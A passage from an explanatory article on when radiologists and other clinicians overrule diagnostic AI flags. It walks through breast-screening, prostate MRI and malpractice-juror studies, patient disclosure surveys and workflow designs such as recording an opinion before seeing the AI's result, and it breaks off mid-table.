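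To find out whether clinicians overrule AI too often, researchers have to count the false alarms clinicians avoided as well as the cancers they missed. Agarwal's team estimated automation neglect (giving the AI too little weight) from probabilities that radiologists reported in an experiment. In screening studies, researchers can count the women whom readers decided not to recall and later find out which of them had cancer.

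### The 93 cancers in the London study

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Lucy Warren and colleagues (2026) started with the screening records of 50,000 women from two NHS centres in London and, after exclusions, compared two ways of screening the same 45,602 women. The human arm used the recall decisions of the two people who originally read each mammogram. The AI arm replaced the second person's decision with that of Google's mammography AI. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, and the other sent every proposed recall.

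Twenty-two readers with an average of 13.5 years' experience then worked in pairs through all 8,732 arbitrations. They first looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one, then at the first reader's notes and, in the AI arm, the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. They did not see the AI's scores. Their decisions affected no patients, and the researchers already knew from 39 months of follow-up which women had cancer.

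After arbitration, the AI arm was no worse than the human arm, with a sensitivity of 49.2% versus 48.0% and a specificity of 96.8% versus 96.5%. Sensitivity is low in both arms because the count includes interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening, as in Kelly's NHS study.

The AI looked much more promising before arbitration. At least one reader in the AI arm had flagged about 124 of the 371 interval and next-round cancers, compared with 51 in the human arm. Arbitration reduced those numbers to 31 and 21, shrinking the AI arm's lead from about 73 cancers to 10.

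The AI flagged 93 cancers that the pairs then decided not to recall. Of these, 13 were found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. The published percentages show roughly how many women the AI flagged in each group.

| Women the AI flagged | Number | Not recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at that screening | about 332 | 13 (4%) |
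| Interval cancer | about 37 | 28 (76%) |
| Cancer found at the next screening | about 68 | 52 (76%) |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |

The pair of readers kept almost all the AI's flags on cancers that the original readers had found. But they rejected correct flags on cancers diagnosed later about as often as they rejected false alarms. So when the original readers had found no cancer, the pair's decision to overrule the AI was almost no help in predicting whether the woman would soon be diagnosed.

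This result is partly due to how the groups were defined. Interval and next-round cancers are those that earlier readers missed, so the group already excluded any that people could easily recognise. The human arm had the same weakness. Arbitration there removed about 60% of false recalls and 59% of the later cancers that a reader had flagged, compared with 73% and 75% in the AI arm. The pairs dismissed a larger share of both when one of the two opinions came from software, but they were no better at telling later cancers from false recalls when both came from people.

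They also overruled people who were right. In the human arm, they decided not to recall 26 women whose cancers the centres had found at the original screening.

### Why the readers rejected the flags

An AI can correctly flag a woman as having cancer but mark the wrong place on the image. Warren and colleagues knew the true position of the cancer in 84 of the 93 women and compared it with the AI's boxes.

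| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other areas | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only areas without cancer | 36 |

So in 36 of the 84 women, the readers were right about every box they rejected. The figure of 93 includes these cases as correct advice because the AI recommended recall and the woman had cancer. The clearest cases of rejected good advice are the 24 women in whom the AI marked only the cancer.

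The 93 women had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 among all the women with cancer. Warren's team suggests that the false marks may have led readers to dismiss the correct ones. But the comparison is partly circular, because the 93 include the 36 women who had only false marks.

Earlier mammograms probably had more influence. About 70 of the 93 women (75%) had one, compared with half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. Readers said the earlier images had changed their decision for about 46 of those 70 women (65.7%). (The paper's discussion gives 71%, or about 50 women.) Google's AI did not use earlier images. An area that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless, but these women had cancer, either in that area or elsewhere.

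Earlier images are still worth consulting. Readers said these images changed their decision, in one direction or the other, in about 1,600 of the arbitrations in the AI arm. Across both arms, 93% of arbitrations concerned women without cancer, so readers who were reassured by comparing images were nearly always right.

The readers were also dissatisfied with the software's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases and in 48% of all the AI arm's arbitrations. In a survey at the end, 15 of 21 said they "somewhat trusted" the software, the second-lowest of five options, and only one chose "very trusted". Twelve thought it flagged too many calcifications to be reliable, and twelve thought it unreliable when earlier images existed.

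Some of this distrust may have come from unfamiliarity, since only one of the 22 readers had used AI before the study. They had watched a ten-minute video and practised on 100 cases with known answers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examined AI flags for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, rather than for cancer. Radiologists rejected 30% of the flags in the first year after their hospitals adopted the software and 12% by the second. The drop could reflect either learning or growing automation bias.

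### Whether overruling was a mistake

The simplest test is to compare the benefits and harms of arbitration. Of the 45,602 women, 44,879 had no cancer and 723 did. Multiplying those numbers by the published specificities and sensitivities gives the following approximate counts.

| | AI arm | Human arm |
|---|---|---|
| False recalls proposed before arbitration | 5,300 | 3,900 |
| False recalls after arbitration | 1,440 | 1,570 |
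| **False recalls removed** | **3,860** | **2,330** |
| Cancers flagged before arbitration | 473 | 403 |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 356 | 347 |
| **Cancers given up** | **117** | **56** |
| False recalls removed per cancer given up | 33 | 42 |

The AI had flagged 93 of the 117 cancers, and only the first human reader had flagged the other 24. Arbitration did more good than harm unless a missed cancer is more than 33 times as bad as a false recall in the AI arm, or more than 42 times as bad in the human arm. Arbitration was therefore slightly harder to justify with AI, because the AI had flagged more cancers for the readers to dismiss.

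The ratio for the AI's flags alone is lower still. The readers rejected 2,307 of its false alarms and 93 of its correct flags, or about 25 to 1. Of the women whose AI flags they rejected, 3.9% were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months.

Whether 25 is too low depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false recall. Radiologists' 2% threshold for biopsying a visible breast lesion implies that they consider a missed cancer about 49 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By that standard, the readers rejected too many flags.

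But this assumes that recalling all 93 women would have found all 93 cancers, which is unlikely. Some tumours may have been too small for any test to detect at the time, or not yet there. Doctors might also have examined the area the AI had marked, judged it harmless and sent the woman home. If recalls had found half of the cancers, the break-even value would double to about 50, almost exactly the weight implied by the 2% threshold. Recalls are known to find only the 13 cancers that doctors did find at the original screening. If they had found no others, overruling the AI would have been a mistake only if a missed cancer were more than about 180 times as bad as a false recall.

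| Share of the 93 cancers that recall would have found | Overruling was a mistake if one missed cancer is worse than |
|---|---|
| All of them | 25 false recalls |
| Half | 50 false recalls |
| Only the 13 found at the original screening | 180 false recalls |

Doctors eventually diagnosed all of the women whose cancers were "missed", so the women lost the benefit of an earlier diagnosis. That benefit can be large for a fast-growing tumour, but it is zero for an overdiagnosed cancer. The example's benefit-to-harm ratio of 4 doesn't apply to these numbers because it concerns treatment, and an unneeded treatment does far more harm than an unneeded recall.

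Recalling every woman whom either reader flagged was unrealistic because it would have raised the AI arm's recall rate from 3.9% to about 12.7%. But the totals do not rule out that readers could have recalled a few more of the women who had cancer, because rejecting flags can be sensible on average and still be wrong for a recognisable minority. The 24 women with only their cancer marked might have been such a minority, but the published figures do not show how many healthy women had equally clear-cut marks.

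### AI flags and radiologists' flags in Stockholm

If radiologists mistrust software in particular, we would expect them to dismiss its flags more often than a colleague's. Karin Dembrower and colleagues examined this in ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in Stockholm in which two radiologists and an AI made by Lunit read the mammograms of nearly 55,000 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, it went to a consensus discussion, where radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. The recall rates in this table come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and most of the counts come from Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. The other counts were calculated from the published totals and percentages.

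| Who flagged the mammogram | Flags | Recalled | Cancers found | PPV of recalls | Cancers found per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 9.7 |
| All three | about 480 | 395 (82.6%) | 135 | 34.2% | 28 |

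The panel recalled a woman three times as often when one radiologist had flagged her as when only the AI had. Yet among the women it recalled, cancer was more than six times as common in those flagged only by the AI. The panel recalled only the most suspicious 4.6% of the AI's flags, and any group chosen that strictly would contain a high share of cancers, so the higher cancer rate is misleading as evidence that the panel was prejudiced against the AI.

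Cancers per flag is a fairer measure because it does not depend on how many women the panel recalled without finding cancer. By this measure, the AI's flags led to a cancer being found about twice as often as a single radiologist's, not six times as often. Even that difference could be due to chance, because it is based on only 19 cancers against 9. Both counts are also minimums, because the panel sent home 1,800 women flagged only by the AI and 1,595 flagged only by one radiologist, and some of them may have had cancer.

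The gap narrows further if only invasive cancers count. The PPV of recalls for these cancers was 13% for the AI's flags and 3.07% for one radiologist's, which works out to 10 or 11 invasive cancers from the AI's flags and 8 from the radiologists'. Nearly half the cancers that only the AI had flagged were in situ, and some of those may have been overdiagnosed. Other cancers that only the AI had flagged were clearly dangerous. One 55-year-old woman, whom neither radiologist had flagged, had an AI score of 73 and a 9 mm invasive tumour that had already spread to a lymph node.

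When only the AI flagged a mammogram, two radiologists had seen no reason for recall, but when only one radiologist flagged it, just one other radiologist and the AI had disagreed. The panel would therefore also have had some reason to be stricter with the AI's flags even if it trusted the AI as much as a colleague. Dembrower's team acknowledges another explanation besides distrust, that the AI may flag mammograms on which the signs of cancer are less obvious to a radiologist.

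The rows with two flags make a better comparison, since each has two readers in favour of recall and one against. When the AI opposed recall, the panel recalled 57% of the women and found 9 cancers. When a radiologist opposed it, the panel recalled 39% and found 61 cancers, from almost the same number of flags. If the AI's opinion had counted as much as a radiologist's, the panel should have recalled the second group more often. Subtle signs may explain part of the difference, but it is the best evidence in the trial that the panel gave the AI too little weight.

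The same rows show that radiologists also overrule the AI's correct all-clears. Of the 360 women whom the panel recalled after both radiologists but not the AI had flagged them, 351 did not have cancer. This group had 39 false recalls for each cancer found, compared with three to four among women flagged only by the AI. A programme that accepts 39 false recalls per cancer in the first group has little reason to limit itself to four in the second. If it recalled fewer women from the first group and more of those flagged only by the AI, it might find more cancers with the same number of recalls.

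The number of additional cancers found would depend on the yield of the additional AI flags, which the averages don't show. If the panel had recalled women flagged only by the AI as often as those flagged by one radiologist, it would have recalled 181 more women. About six cancers among them would have matched the yield of the radiologists' flags. In London, roughly one in 26 women with a rejected AI flag had cancer within 39 months. At that rate, seven of the 181 would have had cancer, so the extra recalls could have been about as productive as those the panel already made. However, London used different software and a longer follow-up, and recall would not have found every cancer.

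Lars Grimm of Duke University titled his 2025 editorial *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*. In AuntMinnie he was more cautious, saying that longer follow-up is needed to determine how many cancers were missed. The existing data support the title for disagreements in which one radiologist had already sided with the AI. They cannot yet show whether the panel was wrong not to recall 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged.

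### Eleven cancers among 1,345 flags

In the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, two or three senior readers reviewed each of the 1,345 mammograms that only the AI had flagged. They had reason to take the AI seriously, because the review was meant to find cancers that routine reading had missed. De Vries and colleagues told them to recall women with subtle changes that might indicate cancer, as well as those with plainly suspicious findings.

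The panel recalled 55 women (4.1%), 11 of whom had cancer. These results closely resemble those for women flagged only by the AI in Stockholm, despite the different software and the panel's instructions.

| | Flags recalled | PPV of recalls | Cancers found per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Aberdeen | 4.1% | 20% | 0.8 |

The PPV of these recalls was also close to the 21.9% that the Aberdeen centre achieved in routine screening. This suggests that the panel recalled women at about its usual level of suspicion. It does not show that the panel recalled enough women, since recalling only the single most suspicious case might have given a PPV of 100%.

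The readers spent no more than 30 seconds on most of the mammograms (848). They recalled seven of the women in this group and found three cancers. They recalled a larger share of the women whose mammograms they studied for longer, reaching five of the 16 whose mammograms took more than two minutes. A fast rejection can still be sound, because a reader can recognise an old scar or a calcified blood vessel at a glance. Scars and calcified vessels accounted for about 10% of the rejections, and in another 1.6% doctors had already investigated the area and found no cancer.

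The most common reason, that the breast looked the same as before, applied to about 690 women. The same reason may have misled the London readers in about half of their 93 cases. If the London rate of 3.9% applied in Aberdeen, about 50 of the 1,290 women whom the panel decided not to recall would be diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. This estimate is rough because the two centres used different AI systems with different operating points. De Vries and colleagues did not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to check it.

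Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive, and three of the four in situ cancers were high-grade, so overdiagnosis is unlikely to account for most of the gain. In four of the 11 women, one of the two routine readers had already wanted a recall, but a third reader had decided against it. The AI's flag led to that correct opinion being reconsidered.

### Disputed prostate scans

In breast screening, most readers' assessments of a lesion are not recorded before they see the AI's. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recorded these initial assessments for prostate MRI. Eight practising radiologists each read 75 scans, 23 of them from men with biopsy-confirmed, clinically significant cancer. For each scan, they gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and its outline of any suspicious area, and then gave a final diagnosis.

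The radiologists were right on 63.2% of scans without the AI and 66.2% with it, while the AI alone was right on 69.3%. They disagreed with the AI in 181 of 600 readings and changed their minds in 37 of those, or 20.4%. They were right in 78% of the readings where they changed their minds, compared with 44% of those where they kept their own opinion.

| | Disagreements | Radiologist switched | Radiologist overruled the AI | Cancer among those overruled |
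|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged, radiologist saw no cancer | 80 | 15 | 65 | 17 (26%) |
| AI did not flag, radiologist saw cancer | 101 | 22 | 79 | 16 (20%) |

The radiologists ended up right in 93 of their 181 disagreements with the AI. They would have been right in 72 if they had never changed their minds and in 109 if they had always followed the AI. Chen and colleagues call this under-reliance, which is correct as far as accuracy is concerned.

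Accuracy, however, counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose instead that a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unneeded biopsy, as it was for the man in the earlier prostate example. When the radiologists overruled the AI's flags, they avoided 48 unneeded biopsies but missed 17 cancers, which are as bad as 68 unneeded biopsies, so overruling did more harm than good. When they overruled its all-clears, they caused 63 unneeded biopsies but caught 16 cancers, which is as good as avoiding 64, so the benefit and harm were about equal. Most of their wrong decisions to overrule the AI led to unneeded biopsies, which a cautious doctor could defend, while the 17 that missed cancers are harder to excuse.

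These 17 are readings rather than separate men, because all eight radiologists read the same scans. The researchers included only men with a biopsy result, and nearly a third of them had significant cancer, so overruling a flag would probably be less dangerous in a typical clinic. The radiologists also worked from a limited set of images.

At least a month later, the researchers tried to correct the under-reliance. They showed each radiologist their own first-round accuracy, both alone and with the AI, along with the AI's accuracy. Each had to answer a question about these figures before continuing. All eight then read 100 scans, this time seeing the AI's verdict from the start.

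In the second round, clinicians disagreed with the AI in 21.6% of readings, slightly less than the 24.5% in their final answers in the first round. But they were right in only 35% of these disagreements, and 26 of the 72 AI flags they overruled were cancers. On the 50 scans that appeared in both rounds, their accuracy was 64.7%, compared with 65.7% in the first round. The second round introduced both feedback and the early display of the AI's verdict, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but the combination did not improve accuracy.

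The feedback did not improve the radiologists' opinion of the software either. They rated its accuracy at 2.4 out of 5 after the first round and 2.1 after the second, and their trust in it fell from 3 to 2.5, though such small changes mean little with eight people. They complained that the AI flagged areas without cancer, missed lesions in the transition zone (the inner part of the prostate) and coped badly with poor images. Several of these complaints may have been fair, since the AI was wrong on nearly a third of the first set of scans. Radiologists who remember its obvious mistakes may find it hard to believe that it is still right more often than they are.

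They also asked for a probability of cancer instead of just a verdict, and Warren's team recommends a confidence value for each mark.

The radiologists differed in which scans they overruled the AI on. When Chen and colleagues took a majority vote of the eight AI-assisted diagnoses in the first round, it was right on 73.3% of scans, more than the AI alone. In the second round, the vote was right on 75% of scans, compared with 76% for the AI.

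## Patients, courts and the cost of being wrong

When a radiologist dismisses an AI flag on a lesion that turns out to be cancer, the patient's lawyer can tell a court that the software found it. An unneeded scan or biopsy usually gives a patient much less to sue over. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* cites a British review of 11 years of claims, in which most claims blaming radiology involved an allegedly missed or delayed tumour diagnosis. In a survey of breast radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

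### How fear of blame lowers the threshold

In the threshold formula, 1 / (1 + B/H), B should measure only how much a patient with cancer gains from immediate treatment. A clinician who also fears blame for a missed cancer acts as if B were larger. Suppose the specialist in the example gives that blame as much weight as the harm to the patient from delay. B/H then doubles from 4 to 8, and the threshold falls from 20% to 11%.

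If biopsy is impossible and errors are independent, a lesion that only the AI suspects has a 19% chance of being cancer. Waiting is slightly better for the patient, but this specialist would treat. Treating 125 such patients would gain 4 units for each of the 24 with cancer and lose 1 unit for each of the 101 without it, a net loss of 5 units. The loss is small because 19% is close to the proper threshold for treatment. The specialist would also treat lesions with a 12% chance of cancer, for a net loss of 40 units per 100 patients.

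An AI flag may increase the fear, since a missed cancer is harder to defend when the software flagged it. The flag then makes treatment more likely in two ways, by raising the probability of cancer and by lowering the clinician's threshold for treatment, but only the first relates to the patient's health. Grayson Baird, a radiology researcher at Brown University, makes a similar point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. He says radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, which leads to anxiety and extra tests for patients.

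Not all radiologists feel this pressure. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 respondents worried about their legal position when they overrode the software, and 20 said that frequent false alerts made them second-guess themselves. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software, radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable doing so. They pointed out that they knew the patient's history and earlier images, while the software analyzed only one X-ray.

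### Mock jurors and missed findings

In an experiment published in NEJM AI in May 2025, Baird, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested whether AI makes jurors harsher. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists whose patients were suing them. One radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The other had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death.

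The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of a case in which a radiologist missed an abnormality. The first version didn't mention AI. In the others, the radiologist had used AI, which had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had found the abnormality. A radiologist who misses something the AI caught could therefore fare worse in court than one who misses it without using AI.

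Participants judged the radiologist less severely when they knew the AI's error rates. Without those rates, people who hear that the software found the abnormality may assume it is nearly always right. The AI in the example would be wrong about 63% of the lesions it flags, and about 96% of the women it flags in ordinary screening. A juror who knows this can see why a careful radiologist might dismiss a flag. But error rates could hurt a radiologist who overruled a product with very few false alarms.

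Giving jurors error rates doesn't fully correct for hindsight. Of the 125 patients in the earlier calculation, only the 24 with cancer would have a reason to sue a specialist who waited. Jurors would therefore see only cases in which waiting turned out badly, even if it was the right policy for the whole group.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* describes a follow-up experiment in which 282 people read a new version of the brain case. A 50-year-old came to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, so the patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage.

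In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with it. Participants sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (75%) when the radiologist read the scan once and in 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read it twice. Penn State describes participants as almost 50% more likely to side against the radiologist who read the scan once, but these figures show an increase of 41%.

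The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so the participants must have been judging how the radiologist reached the decision. The experiment can't show whether they rewarded the radiologist for the extra reading or for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

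### Rejecting advice about treatment

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician's treatment decision after AI advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants and extended it to Germany, where courts usually rely on independent medical experts instead of juries. Both studies concerned treatment choices that turned out badly, which is different from missing a finding.

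In the case, a patient with ovarian cancer came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the physician had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice and physician's response | 1,202 American laypeople | 1,358 German laypeople | 248 German physicians |
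|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper's text prints 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

All three groups gave the lowest rating to physicians who rejected advice to give standard care. American laypeople also rated physicians who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice slightly lower, by 0.42 points, than those who gave it with the AI's support.

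A specialist's decision to wait despite an AI flag is easier to defend if waiting is standard care. At a 10% chance of cancer, the usual advice is another scan for a lung nodule but biopsy for a breast lesion, so waiting would be much harder to defend for the breast lesion.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that all three groups consider accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice equally reasonable. The evidence for this is weak among the German physicians, because the data are compatible with a gap of up to 0.67 points in favour of accepting, nearly as large as the 0.72-point gap for standard advice.

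### What these experiments leave out

The 75% in the brain case comes from participants who read a short description and answered a question, so it is not a radiologist's chance of losing a lawsuit. Real jurors hear opposing experts and discuss the case with each other. The patient's lawyers must also prove that the mistake caused the harm, which Tacconelli's team told participants to assume. The team excluded nearly half of the American participants, mostly for failing attention checks or not finishing the survey, and real courts can't select jurors that way.

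The experiments also start from a patient who has already been harmed. A clinician's legal risk depends on how often a decision causes harm, how often harmed patients sue and how those suits end. Most malpractice claims settle out of court and leave no public record, as Penn State notes, so researchers have little to compare the experiments with. Jurors' attitudes still matter when cases settle, since lawyers presumably decide what to offer partly by predicting what a jury would do.

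The law is also still developing. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, describes the rules on liability for errors involving AI as ambiguous. Public attitudes may change too. Members of the public in the NHS evaluation expected patients to become less tolerant of errors as AI improves. Tacconelli's American participants, surveyed in 2023, gave much the same answers as those in the earlier experiment.

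### The rejected flag on file

A rejected AI flag can be used in court only if a record of it survives. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images. In the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists followed false flags slightly more often when they believed the AI's result would stay on file. The effect may be larger when a real lawsuit is possible.

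Carey (2026) reports in *ECR: What's the follow-up when radiologists reject AI findings?* that some radiologists at a European congress in March 2026 asked whether a recorded disagreement with the AI could count against them. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist and consultant, replied that trends matter more than single cases. If a whole department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the fault is probably in the AI, and if only one radiologist does, it may be in the radiologist. This is a sensible way to monitor software, but it won't reassure radiologists much, because a lawsuit is about a single case.

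Harvey estimates that radiologists and AI disagree on up to 5% to 10% of reports. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 100 scans with AI could record five to ten disagreements a day, most of them harmless. A jury that saw only the one that led to harm would not know how common such disagreements are.

A record can also protect the radiologist. The follow-up brain experiment suggests that jurors are more lenient if they know the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. A note made at the time, such as "unchanged since 2023", would show that the radiologist considered the flag and had a reason to reject it. Deleting the AI's output would remove this context along with the flag.

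In *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, a survey about AI for diagnosing prostate cancer from tissue, every patient wanted the hospital to keep a record of the AI's output. Of 130 patients, 110 wanted the record to include all the details.

### A lung scan with two recommendations

Patients can also penalise a doctor who disagrees with AI. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine they had just had a lung screening scan. Depending on the version, the AI or the radiologist measured a nodule as either 7 mm (1–2% risk of cancer) or 9 mm (5–15% risk). The smaller measurement came with advice to repeat the CT in six months, and the larger one with advice to have an immediate PET-CT. Participants then chose a test and rated the radiologist.

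| AI's advice | Radiologist's advice | Chose PET-CT now | Agreement with radiologist (1–6) | Rating of radiologist (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Wait | 37% | 4.57 | 7.45 |
| Wait | Wait | 37% | 4.55 | 7.55 |
| PET-CT | Wait | 52% | 4.01 | 6.82 |
| Wait | PET-CT | 64% | 4.63 | 7.58 |

Participants rated a radiologist lower for recommending less testing than the AI, but not for recommending more. Agreeing with the AI did not improve the radiologist's rating. A radiologist who wants to please patients therefore has a reason to follow an AI when it flags a scan but not when it clears one. Madanay and colleagues warn that this could lead to unnecessary tests and procedures.

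They also suggest that patients may trust AI over the clinician when the AI recommends more aggressive care, but the choices in the table suggest that participants gave the radiologist's opinion more weight. Compared with the version in which both advised waiting, the AI's advice to have a PET-CT raised the share who chose one by 15 percentage points, while the same advice from the radiologist raised it by 28. Participants also leaned towards whichever opinion called for more testing.

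Their general attitude to medicine also mattered. About 40% were "maximizers", who prefer to do everything possible, and 19% were "minimizers", who prefer to wait and do only what is necessary. Maximizers agreed less than people in between with a radiologist who went against the AI and advised waiting, but minimizers did not clearly agree more. Madanay and colleagues think the minimizers may have trusted the AI or been frightened by its result. With only 302 minimizers across its four versions, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest effect.

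The participants were not real screening patients, most of whom have smoked heavily, and were not told how accurate either opinion was. Real patients at higher risk might find it even harder to accept advice to wait. HealthDay's *Patients Mainly Prefer AI as Second Reader for Screening Mammogram* reports that in an American survey about mammography, 94.2% of participants would have further tests if only the radiologist recommended recall, and 92.6% if only the AI did.

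### What to tell the patient

Most patients say they want to know when their doctor disagrees with the AI. McGhee, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, surveyed 226 people about to have a CT or MRI scan at an American hospital. About 90% wanted the report to explain why the doctor disagreed with the AI. But when asked later in the survey how the doctor should proceed after a disagreement, 40% chose an option in which the doctor considers the AI's result without telling them directly. In another survey of 1,041 patients, described in AuntMinnie's *Most patients want to know if AI being used for imaging reports*, 96% wanted to know if AI had helped with the report.

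Clinicians get little help from professional guidance. In 2021, American, Canadian and British regulators published ten principles for medical machine learning, including one on how well people and AI perform as a team. Madanay and colleagues cite these principles but say health systems still have no template for reporting AI use to patients.

A patient who is told that the radiologist and the AI disagreed can ask for a second opinion, which could catch a mistake by the radiologist. The patient can also question a recommendation that may partly reflect the doctor's fear of blame.

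Of the 18 radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance*, 10 said patients should be informed about the use of AI and able to consent to it, but 5 said this was unnecessary if a radiologist reviewed the result. These 5 compared AI with the image processing that patients never hear about.

Disclosure can also do harm. Pesapane's group in Milan asked 600 women to imagine receiving different mammography reports, and EMJ's *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography* summarises the results. When a report included a conflicting AI result with no explanation, the share of women who felt anxious rose from 16% to 58%, the share who would seek a second opinion from 8.7% to 50%, and the share who would consider legal action from 38.7% to 60.7%. The initial 38.7% is so high that the women's answers probably overstate what they would do in real life.

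A note explaining the AI's role and limits reduced anxiety to 25.3% and largely preserved trust in the radiologist. But such a note would presumably reassure women just as well when the AI was right, so hospitals should not judge an explanation only by how calm it leaves patients.

In the London study, 3.9% of the women whose AI flags the readers rejected were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. If a screening programme told 1,000 such women about the flag without explaining it, and they reacted as the women in Milan did, roughly 413 more would seek a second opinion. About 16 of those would have cancer, and a second radiologist might not see it either. For flags radiologists can readily explain, such as an old scar, the worry caused by routine disclosure would probably outweigh the benefit.

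The case for disclosure is much stronger for an indeterminate lesion like the one in the example, because the patient already knows about the lesion and has to live with the decision to treat or wait. According to Madanay and colleagues, giving the patient two recommendations may leave them to choose between a doctor and a machine, but giving only one may be too paternalistic if both options are medically reasonable.

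The specialist can avoid much of this by giving the patient one estimate and two options. For the example lesion, the specialist could explain that the AI found it suspicious, that the specialist thinks it is probably benign, and that about 19 in 100 people in this situation have cancer. The specialist should add that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower, and that the estimate already takes the AI's flag into account. Otherwise the patient may think the flag adds to the 19% risk.

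Because 19% is so close to the threshold, the patient's preferences can decide whether to treat or wait. In the example, the benefit of treatment (B) is 4 because a patient with cancer gains 5 but also suffers the treatment's harm (H) of 1. If a patient minds that harm half as much, B is 4.5 and H is 0.5, so the threshold is 10% and treatment is better. If they mind it twice as much, B is 3 and H is 2, so the threshold is 40% and waiting is better. The specialist has to ask about specific harms, such as losing part of a lung, because a general preference for action doesn't show how a person would feel about them. A patient who dreads a missed cancer may reasonably choose treatment at a probability where most people would wait, but the specialist should not make that choice for them out of fear of a lawsuit.

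## Workflows that decide when the AI's opinion counts

Hospitals choose when clinicians see the AI's opinion and what happens if they disagree with it. These choices can make particular mistakes less likely even if the software's accuracy stays the same.

| Design | Error it mainly targets | Strongest test so far | Decision it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician records an opinion before seeing the AI's | Following wrong advice | Reader experiments | Recall or treatment |
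| AI decides alone when confident | Combining two opinions badly | Simulation on past mammograms | Recall |
| AI shows how uncertain it is | Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice | Conference result | Recall, possibly treatment |
| AI's score sets the number of readers | Missed cancers, wasted reading time | Randomised trial in live care | Recall |
| Disagreement triggers another reader or test | Rejecting right advice | Live screening, for another reader only | Recall, biopsy and so treatment |
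| Hospital reviews rejected flags and trains readers | Both kinds of error | Little direct evidence | Recall or treatment |

"Live care" means the design affected real patients. Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, and none of the studies below measured whether patients with an indeterminate lesion received the right treatment.

### Recording an opinion first

In a read-first design, clinicians record their own opinion, then open the AI's result and decide whether to revise it. This order is meant to prevent automation bias, since the AI's result can't influence the clinician's initial opinion. Many approved AI products work this way, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*.

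*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared showing radiologists an AI's results from the start with showing them only after the radiologists had given their own answers. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight had to answer first. The researchers favoured images on which other radiologists had disagreed, and they counted a finding as present if at least half of those other radiologists had reported it.

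| | AI shown from the start | Opinion recorded first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
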